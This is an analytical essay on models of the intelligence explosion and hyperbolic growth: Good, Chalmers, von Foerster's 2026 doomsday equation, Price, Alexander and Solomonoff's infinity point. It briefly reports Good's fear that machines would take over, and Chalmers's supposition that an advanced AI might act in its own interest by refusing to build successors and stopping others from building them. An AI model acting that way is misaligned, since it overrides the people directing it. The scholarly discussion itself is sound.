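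The larger problem is the move from step 6 to step 7. Good did not say how long a machine takes to design its successor or how much better the successor is. His argument contains no equation, rate of growth or infinity. He had a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics and could easily have supplied an equation, but he thought the later machines could not be predicted. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asked. The argument is compatible with exponential growth, hyperbolic growth, and even intelligence that levels off just above that of the first machine.

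Good needed an unstated premise to rule out that last possibility. Each machine must be able to design a better successor, and the improvement must not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.

### How fast the margin can shrink

Suppose intelligence can be scored on a scale, the best human designers score 100, and the first machine they design scores 110. The table shows three ways later generations of machines could improve. In the first, every generation is 10 percent better than the one before. In the second, the gains are 10 percent, then 10/2 percent, 10/3 percent, 10/4 percent and so on. In the third, the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on.

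| Generation | Gain stays at 10 percent | Gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number | Gain halves every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 119.4 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 133 | 121.3 |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 167 | 121.4 |
| 1,000 | a 44-digit number | 210 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, the total gain converges. Every machine designs a better one, forever, as step 6 requires, but none scores above 121.4. Steps 1 to 6 can therefore all be true while step 7 is false.

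The scores in the middle column have no ceiling, because the gains add up like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. But this growth is too slow to call an explosion. The score takes more than 600 generations to double and about six billion to reach ten times the human level, or roughly 17 million years at one generation a day. Good's conclusion requires growth much closer to that in the left-hand column.

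None of the columns includes time. The left-hand column grows like a chain reaction past its critical size. It would therefore reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrank fast enough, and Good did not suggest that it would.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Philosophers paid little attention to Good's argument until David Chalmers rebuilt it in a form that they could attack premise by premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

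1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he committed himself to far less than Good, who had expected the machine by 2000. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

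The second premise depends on people having made AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programming and machine learning usually qualify. Biological reproduction does not because, as he noted, getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. This answers Bowden better than Good did, since the usual method of making brains may be easy, but nobody knows how to improve it to make much better ones.

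The third premise is Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers claimed that, absent defeaters, AI₁ will create an AI₂ at least δ more intelligent than itself, AI₂ will create an AI₃ at least δ more intelligent than itself, and so on. Because each step adds at least δ, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

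Each link in this chain depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He called it the argument's most crucial assumption. It amounts to a strong form of the premise missing from Good's argument.

For example, if human designers score 100, the best machine they can design might score 110. That machine is 1.1 times as able as they are, so by the proportionality thesis the best machine it can design is at least 1.1 times as good as theirs, and scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133.1. The left-hand column of the table lists these minimum scores.

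If the thesis fails, even slightly, there is a ceiling. Suppose that multiplying a designer's ability by some factor g multiplies the ability of its best design only by g^e, with e below 1. The first gain is a factor of 1.1, the second 1.1^e, the third 1.1^(e²), and so on. Multiplying all of them together gives 1.1 raised to the power 1 + e + e² + …, which is 1.1^(1/(1 − e)). The ceiling depends enormously on e:

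- With e = 0.5, the scores never pass 121.
- With e = 0.9, they never pass 259.
- With e = 0.99, they never pass about 1.4 million.

The thesis can therefore be false and the conclusion still true, because machines could far surpass humans even if their ability has a ceiling. Chalmers pointed out that the argument only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, not for infinitely many. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human score, 49 generations of 10 percent improvement are enough, and any e above about 0.98 will eventually reach that level. If the first machine is twice as able as its makers instead of 10 percent more able, an e of 0.85 is enough.

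These conditions are still demanding, and neither Good nor Chalmers had a measurement of e. Researchers have since tried to measure a related quantity, the returns to research effort in computing.

### The main objections

Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after, as in the right-hand column of the table. He gave three replies. First, a 10 percent increase is likely to bring intellectual breakthroughs, which could make the next increase larger than 10 percent. Second, small differences in ability among humans already lead to large differences in what they design, since Turing designed a computer whereas an average person designs nothing important. Third, even if intelligence improves only a little, a large increase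 in speed would produce some of the same effects.

The first reply merely restates the disputed claim. The second shows that a somewhat better designer can make a vastly more important thing, but the proportionality thesis is about making a more intelligent thing, and Turing's computer was less intelligent than Turing. Observing a designer and its successors over several generations would help settle the matter, but nobody has yet done so. The third reply seems right, though it replaces Good's argument with a different one.

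Chalmers treated the argument about speed separately and called it the speed explosion. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each generation then takes half as long as the last, and both speed and intelligence become infinite after four years. But if the percentage gains in intelligence halve each time, speed still becomes infinite after four years, while intelligence rises to only about 21.4 percent above the first machine's.

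Chalmers used "singularity" for Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He thought the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, perhaps at a level far above human capacity.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), which answers 26 commentaries on the original article, Chalmers responded that his definitions rule out such a series because every step must be at least δ. This is correct and answers the objection to the argument's logic, but a premise could still be false in the way McDermott's series describes. None of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis itself, which mildly disappointed Chalmers.

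A more basic objection is that there may be no single scale of intelligence. Good compared the machine with people on "all the intellectual activities", which avoids the problem for the first machine because it outperforms them in every one. The problem returns when we ask how much better the second machine is than the first. A machine might be much better than its designer at algebra but slightly worse at designing machines, and then the chain would stop.

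Even if a scale exists, the choice of units matters. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, rising in equal steps of 1. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60, and the steps shrink towards zero, so the premise of a fixed minimum step holds only on the first scale. Chalmers therefore measured δ as a ratio and required a scale on which a fixed multiple of the human score, such as a hundred, would reasonably count as superintelligence.

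He also offered a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It assumes a self-amplifying capacity, G, for which he gives the example of programming ability. Systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G still. It also assumes some capacity H that people care about, perhaps a kind of reasoning, which rises whenever G rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, then G will explode and H will follow, unless something prevents this.

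Framing the argument around a specific ability, such as programming, improves it by raising a question that someone could in principle investigate: how much better at programming are the programs that a better programmer writes? It also shows that the word "intelligence" covers many abilities that may not improve together. Chalmers pointed out that an explosion in one ability would improve only the abilities correlated with it, whereas Good had assumed it would improve them all. Chalmers thought a link with the ability to do science more plausible than a link with the ability to be happy.

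The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers "consistently refused" to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, but only by comparison with humans and a mouse. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion by that measure would still be hugely significant.

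Chalmers came to think that the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. Good had met the second possibility in a science fiction story and dismissed it in two sentences. Chalmers took it more seriously because an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a successor was against its interests, and might also be able to stop others from creating one.

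### Good's later doubts

Chalmers quotes Good's claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, but stops before the condition that the machine be docile. Readers who knew the paper only from such quotations could easily take Good for an optimist, although he had mentioned extermination in 1958. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

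Good's last known statement on the subject is in a biographical note that the IEEE Computer Society requested in 1998, when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote the note in the third person. Barrat says that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony and that he learned of it years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, who gave him a copy after Good died in 2009.

In the passage that Barrat prints, Good recalled that his 1965 paper opened with a sentence about the survival of man. He had written that sentence while the Cold War was going on, but by 1998 he suspected that "extinction" would be a better word than "survival". He compared people to lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

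Good's wording suggests that he changed his mind only about the consequences for people, and even about those he was tentative, writing "suspects". He did not withdraw the argument that machines would design better machines, and he still expected them to take over. Barrat calls the change a U-turn, and Pendleton told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

He gave international competition as the reason, though he had once dismissed it. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and imagined what would happen if America and Russia each built one first. The two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together".

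## Von Foerster's population equation and its infinity in November 2026

I. J. Good forecast an intelligence explosion but gave no growth rate for it. While he was still working out his argument, three people in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois published an equation that reached infinity on a Friday in November 2026. The equation describes human population, not machines, but its growth rate rises with the size already reached, and that kind of feedback could take an intelligence explosion to infinity. The three fitted the equation to almost two thousand years of data, and the date has now passed, so anyone can check which part of the feedback failed.

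Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician, as MacEachern (2026) points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and the paper has a good deal of showmanship.

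### A coalition against nature

Von Foerster and his coauthors started from dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a does not depend on N, the population grows exponentially.

Biologists usually assume that the per-capita growth rate *a* falls as the population *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This assumption gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that curve for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, but they thought people were different because people communicate. In their account, animals that communicate poorly are in a game where one player's gain is almost always another's loss, while people can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition might be better at fending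 off hazards and improving living conditions, in which case *a* would rise with *N*.

The authors wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), which makes the growth law

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

This is hyperbolic growth, though the k here is the reciprocal of the one in the general formula. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where K sets the scale and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday".

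The coalition argument explains why a should rise with N but not how fast, so the authors estimated the rate from the data. Their equation already implied an infinity, because every positive k leads to one, and the data determined only its date.

### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. They then chose the three constants that minimized the squared errors:

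- **Date of the infinity, t₀:** 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- **Exponent, k:** 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- **Scale, K:** 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion

The root-mean-square deviation between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. Because k is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026.

Von Foerster and his coauthors had suggested that the percentage growth rate, a, might depend only weakly on the population, N. Their fit showed a much stronger dependence: doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, also found that the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population, which is the same law with k exactly 1.

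The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice of day a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The paper contains two arithmetic slips. The population doubles when (t₀ − t)^k halves, so the time left until t₀ must shrink to 2^(−1/k), or 0.497, of what it was. Each doubling therefore takes 0.503 of the time left. The paper's own equation for doubling times gives the same answer, but the printed figure is 0.445. For 1960, the correct figure gives a doubling time of 34 years and the printed one gives 30. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives about 30 years for 1960, which is closer to the result from the printed figure. The paper also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but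 its equations give 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The printed value seems to come from dividing k by K without first raising K to the power 1/k. Neither slip affects the date, which came directly from the fit.

To show that the date was stable, von Foerster and his colleagues estimated how well earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures of their time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This is better evidence than a small deviation, because a curve that fit the data by chance would not usually keep giving the same date as new data came in. But it only shows that the population had followed the hyperbola so far, not when the feedback would stop.

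The constants are also less certain than the printed errors suggest, since those errors hold only if the law is exactly right. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an app for trying other values, and reports a reasonably nice fit with a doomsday around 2100 and k = 1.17. That fit was made by eye and isn't as good as von Foerster's. If the curve passes through 3 billion in 1960, it gives about 2 billion for 1900, while von Foerster's formula gives 1.5 billion. The real figure was about 1.6 billion.

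### A first human 200 billion years ago

Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it puts the first human (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than the origin of the universe, which astronomers then dated to about 24 billion years ago and now date to 13.8 billion.

The formula fails for the distant past because it makes small populations grow far too slowly. At N = 1, the growth rate is a₀, about four parts in a trillion per year, so a population of one would take more than a hundred billion years to reach two.

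Von Foerster and his coauthors treated this as a bit of fun, but they also gave a sensible reason for it. They wrote that, far enough back, the assumption that members of the population can communicate loses its meaning. The equation holds only while the feedback behind it operates, and this applies to the future as well as the past.

### What the authors meant by it

The paper's subtitle predicts an infinity only if the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to a warning. As TIME told its readers in 1960, he did not really expect the human race to fill the universe in 66 years.

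The warning was unusual because it predicted disaster even with enough food. Pessimists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus expected the population to outgrow its food supply. Von Foerster and his coauthors replied that technology had kept up with population growth for a hundred generations, through several revolutions in how people lived, and would probably keep up for three more. Their great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but "be squeezed to death". MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers in the University of Illinois archives, found that the group had first planned to write that humanity would choke.

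Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that would work like a thermostat. To hold numbers constant, it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or an average of just over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and more so the longer people waited. They listed others' suggestions, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and one-way space travel.

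In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before finite resources did it for them. That agrees with the text. Rocha also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so nobody can predict their future from past data. The text gives little support for this. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that they could predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years", and they did not expect the birth rate to fall unless somebody built a mechanism to lower it.

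### The argument in Science

Readers of the journal could not always tell how serious the paper was. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters that Science printed in 1961. The correspondents included Ansley Coale, a leading demographer, and the authors replied to both batches. MacEachern describes the replies as spirited and says that von Foerster never broke character. Von Foerster once mistook a joke letter for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise in a hurry when the journal told him of his mistake.

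In April 1962 von Foerster and his coauthors published *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection works out what follows if certain trends continue, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contained both, a projection in its subtitle and a forecast in its promise to predict doomsday to within a decade. Because the projection is purely mathematical, later population growth could refute only the forecast.

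For a long time, population growth seemed to support von Foerster's equation. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin concluded in Science that doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported in the same journal that world population was "still ahead of schedule". In 1990 Umpleby compared the dispute to a scientific revolution. He argued that demographers assumed populations tend towards stability, whereas natural scientists such as von Foerster had noticed that the human population was unstable because communication let people enlarge their own resources.

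### The formula and the record

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The figures for 1930, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 2011 are milestones from a booklet by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and those for 2000 and 2020 are United Nations estimates. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the latest figure, also from the United Nations. The formula's values are for 1 January, except in the last row.

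| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Serrin and Umpleby were right about the number of people, which stayed above the formula's prediction until the early 1990s. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) says the population began to fall behind in about 1993, halfway to doomsday.

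The growth rate had diverged from the formula well before that. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year, faster than the 1.7 percent the formula required. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 percent a year, when the formula required 2.1 percent, and between 1987 and 2011 it grew by 1.4 percent a year, when the formula required 3.8 percent. In 1987 the population was still above the formula's figure, although it had been growing too slowly to stay there. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a hyperbolic law than the total, because the law describes how the growth rate changes, and the total responds much later.

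The forecast fails even if the infinity is moved to May 2032, the latest date within the printed margin of error. That date is still to come, but with the other constants unchanged, the equation would give about 33 billion people in November 2026, four times the real number.

Demographers got better forecasts than von Foerster's equation gave by tracking births and deaths separately. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was only slightly too high. The demographers' assumption of stability, which Umpleby regarded as the old way of thinking, was closer to the truth over the whole period.

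### What gave way

Even if nothing else had stopped the growth, the limits of human reproduction would have. If every woman had ten children, all of them survived to have children of their own, and generations were 25 years apart, the population would multiply by five in each generation, or grow by 6.4 percent a year. The formula passes that rate in 2011. From May 2025 it requires the population to double in less than nine months, which is impossible even if every woman is always pregnant, because one pregnancy per woman, leaving twins aside, adds only half as many people as there are already.

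According to the formula, all the land on Earth would become as crowded as Manhattan only about two weeks before the population became infinite. It would hold one person per square metre about eleven hours before that date.

None of these limits took effect. Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, when there were between three and four billion people and food production was keeping up. Couples had begun to have fewer children although they could afford to feed more. Cohen criticizes von Foerster because "he didn't allow for the possibility" of such a choice. This is slightly unfair, since von Foerster proposed the peoplo-stat, but he did expect the choice to need a good deal of enforcement.

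In November 1960 a woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had seen the report in TIME, wrote to von Foerster about women she knew who had no safe way to avoid pregnancy. She argued that if women could have only the children they wished for, the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated", a forecast that has held up much better than his equation. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern found her letter among von Foerster's papers.

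The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance. This is almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to make. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of people live in countries where women average fewer than the 2.1 children needed to replace the parents' generation. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that humanity as a whole has probably fallen below replacement this year. The population is still growing, mainly because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

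The equation failed because it assumed that greater productive power would keep turning into more people. Productive power kept growing, and world output per person has risen enormously since 1960, but people spent the gains on other things, and the growth rate a stopped rising with the population N. This happened decades before any physical or biological limit would have forced it, so the amount of land or food would have been a poor guide to when the hyperbola would end.

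### Price's argument from absurdity

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, found a similar absurdity in the growth of science but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he showed that the numbers of scientists and scientific journals had grown exponentially for about three hundred years, doubling every ten to fifteen years and increasing by a factor of about a hundred thousand overall.

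Price then argued that if science grew by another factor of a hundred, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Doubling every fifteen years, science would grow about tenfold in fifty years, so this "scientific doomsday" was no more than about a century away. Since it could not happen, he argued, exponential growth had to become logistic.

Price argued that the growth of science must slow, without relying on an infinity. His curve is finite at every date, but the number of scientists was growing faster than the population. Since there cannot be more scientists than people, that growth has to slow eventually. His argument is safer than von Foerster's equation because it does not depend on knowing what makes science grow.

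The weakness of this argument is that it gives only the latest date by which growth must slow. Price guessed that science had already passed the midpoint of its logistic curve in the 1940s or 1950s. On such a curve the midpoint is half the ceiling, so science could at most have doubled from there. But scientists now publish many times more papers each year than they did then. Price was right that the curve had to bend, but his date was far too early. With population, the same reasoning would have shown that the hyperbola had to end before November 2026, but not that it would end in the 1960s.

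Price's ceiling also depends on scientists being people. If machines could do research, there could be more researchers than people.

### Machines in place of children

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explored that possibility in a 2019 essay. He called the essay very speculative and credited most of the good ideas in it to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Alexander began with an island whose coconuts can feed a hundred people. If the islanders find a way to double the harvest, the population can double too. If each person has a small chance of making such a discovery, a bigger population makes more discoveries, which feed a still bigger population, so the growth rate rises with the number of people. Alexander attributed this mechanism to von Foerster, but the 1960 paper describes coalitions and communication and does not include inventors. The economist Michael Kremer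 built a model that does include them in 1993.

The loop has three links: people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. Alexander argued that the third link weakened in two stages. For most of history, people lived near subsistence and used any extra output to raise more children. But a population can only grow so fast, however much food it has. From about 1650, output in England and the Netherlands began to grow faster than population, and the surplus made people richer. Then, as countries grew rich, couples chose to have smaller families, so higher output no longer led to more people.

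He found the same break in the world economy. For thousands of years, the economy's doubling time had been shrinking on a path that pointed to an infinity in the early 21st century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking, and growth has been roughly exponential since, so he concluded that the singularity had been cancelled.

Machines had replaced much human labour by then, but this did not keep the loop going. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but, unlike them, cannot discover anything. Money spent on tractors therefore raised output without adding to the number of minds looking for new ideas.

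Alexander argued that AI could restore the missing link, because money would buy computers, the computers would run AI researchers, and their discoveries would produce more money. Suppose the economy's growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers and starts at 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth stays at 2 percent. If the number rises in proportion to output, each doubling of output doubles the growth rate, and output becomes infinite after 1/0.02 = 50 years.

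Unlike Good's argument, which requires each machine to design a better one, Alexander's allows the machines to stay at human level, provided that people can keep making more of them. It therefore does not need Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but it does need two other assumptions. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas must not cancel out the gain from extra researchers. The machines must also be able to do all of the research, because any part that still needed a person would again depend on the human population.

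The historical evidence for the argument is rather weak. Figures for output before modern times are rough guesses, and Alexander admitted that he judged by eye from heavily transformed graphs and set aside many outliers. British data, which are better than most, followed a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850. The case for AI depends on whether money can buy researchers and on how much those researchers find, not on this history.

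It also depends on whether the owners of AI systems spend their income on research. The population loop ended because parents had other uses for their income, and the owners may also have other uses for theirs. They have a stronger motive to reinvest than parents had, since a discovery can pay for the next computer, while a child rarely earns back its cost to the parents. The loop would also run faster, because raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while building a computer takes months and copying a program onto it takes minutes. Each trip around the loop would still take at least those months, and by Ord's theorem that minimum rules out a true infinity. Alexander did not expect one either. He thought the process would run into some other bottleneck, though perhaps only after the world had become very strange.

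## Solomonoff's equations of 1985 and the infinity point

Ray Solomonoff had turned a loop much like Alexander's into equations in 1985. In his version, a fixed yearly budget buys computers that do research, their discoveries make computing cheaper, and the same budget then buys more computers. After a few years, the research community becomes infinite at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

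In *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, Hall (2013) described Solomonoff's 1985 equations as "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity. That seems fair, since Good's 1965 argument has no equations and von Foerster's equation is not about machines.

Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him probability. In 1956 he took part in the summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, that gave artificial intelligence its name. His wife, Grace Solomonoff, recalls in her biography *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that most of the ideas there led to programs based on logic, while he argued for machines that learn from examples and predict what comes next. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, which predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering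 every computer program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* names him as the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, although the field's best-known measure is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who found it independently.

Solomonoff worried early about what thinking machines would do to people. As a student he called for a conference of scientists on the dangers of cybernetics, but got no response. Dowe (2013), in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, quotes him as feeling in the 1960s that artificial intelligence would be "a sudden occurrence", which was why he wanted many people to think about the problems beforehand.

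### Seven milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of AI into seven milestones:

- **A:** the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, which would cover learning, forming new concepts and storing information usefully.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read.
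- **E:** a machine that solves problems about as well as a human, presumably in mathematics, science and industry.
- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

He thought B was the main bottleneck and estimated that it would take between 1 and 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years later. If "a few" means three, his likely range for E runs from about 1995 to 2023. F would take not much more than another ten years.

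Solomonoff's equations do not include milestone C, self-improvement. He knew that self-improvement was hard. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself. From milestone E onwards, Solomonoff relied on copying instead. Training the first intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because the contents of one machine's memory can be copied directly into another's. The machines in the equations therefore become cheaper and more numerous, but not cleverer.

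### The two equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as the unit. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly budget, measured by what it would buy at starting prices, so R = 0.1 buys a tenth of a human community in the first year. Solomonoff's equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

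d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The spending equation gives the rate at which the budget adds researchers. In the progress equation, the percentage improvement in computing is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 per year. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

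To combine them, rewrite the progress equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the spending equation. The x cancels, and so does the time, leaving dx/dc = Ac/R. Adding this up from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R).

Putting this x into the spending equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is 1, the community grows at the rate R, so any positive budget makes it grow. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the growth is hyperbolic. With no budget, c stays at 1 and the cost of computing keeps halving every four years.

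The equation has an exact solution. If the budget R is above A/2, or about 0.087, the infinity comes after T = (2/(As)) arctan s years, where s = √(2R/A − 1). If R is below A/2, T is (1/(As)) ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)), where s = √(1 − 2R/A).

| Budget R | Years to infinity, exact | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff printed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

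His figures are all about a tenth of a year too late, but the error does not affect his argument. Perhaps he solved the equation in small time steps, a method that always lags slightly behind a steepening curve.

The budget has little effect on when the infinity arrives. Cutting it from 1 to 0.01 delays the infinity by only 17 years. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time the human community alone takes to make computing ten times cheaper.

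Hall objected that a model like this consumes infinite physical resources in a finite time, because each round of improvement requires the same spending on machinery and the rounds keep getting shorter. His objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff's equations, in which spending is fixed per year. With R at 0.1, total spending up to the infinity point is only 1.1 times the starting price of one human community. But the equations then imply that a finite sum of money buys an infinite number of researchers, which is no more plausible.

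Solomonoff's equations produce a speed singularity, not an intelligence singularity, as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter defines the terms in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A speed singularity is an infinite increase in computing resources. An infinite number of machines with the ability of an average computer scientist would do an enormous amount of work, but nothing in the model makes any of them smarter than the people they copy.

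### How Solomonoff read the infinity

Solomonoff did not expect an infinite community. When infinities occur in science, he wrote, they usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because engineers kept switching to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits to large-scale integration. He could see new technologies coming that would cut the cost by several more factors of ten. For anything after those, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

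He still used the equations for a forecast. He guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, so ten thousand brains' worth, enough to match the computer science community, cost $100 billion. If the price of computing halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, bringing the $100 billion down to $100 million. The equations start there, in about 2025. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would have R = 0.1 and reach the infinity point 11 years later, in about 2036.

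"Though infinity is a bit high," Solomonoff added, growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years seemed very likely, and that would be milestone G. He noted that relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and large computers had arrived over a century, which gave people time to adjust, though they often did so badly. A community a hundred times larger would produce that much change in a single year.

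So Solomonoff rejected the infinity and kept the factor of 100. Whether he was entitled to do both depends on where the equations fail.

### The last fourteen months

With R = 0.1, nearly all of the growth comes at the very end.

| Community size c | Years since the start | Time left until the infinity | Computing per dollar x | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 years | 1 | 4 years |
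| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14 months | 87 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 4 days | 870,000 | 35 hours |

The machines don't match the humans until halfway through the wait. A community of 100 arrives only six weeks before the infinity, close to the point where Solomonoff expected the equations to break down.

By then computing has to be about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start, when it already had to be a thousand times cheaper than in 1985. The total reduction since 1985 is a factor of nearly nine million, or almost seven orders of magnitude. Solomonoff's "several more orders of magnitude" may or may not include a reduction that large.

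If computing instead stops improving at some limit, the budget then adds a constant number of researchers each year, and the infinity disappears. The factor of 100 may still hold, depending on the limit.

| Limit on the improvement in x after the start | Community size when it is reached | Years until the community reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 11 | 19 |
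| 10 | 3.4 | 104 |

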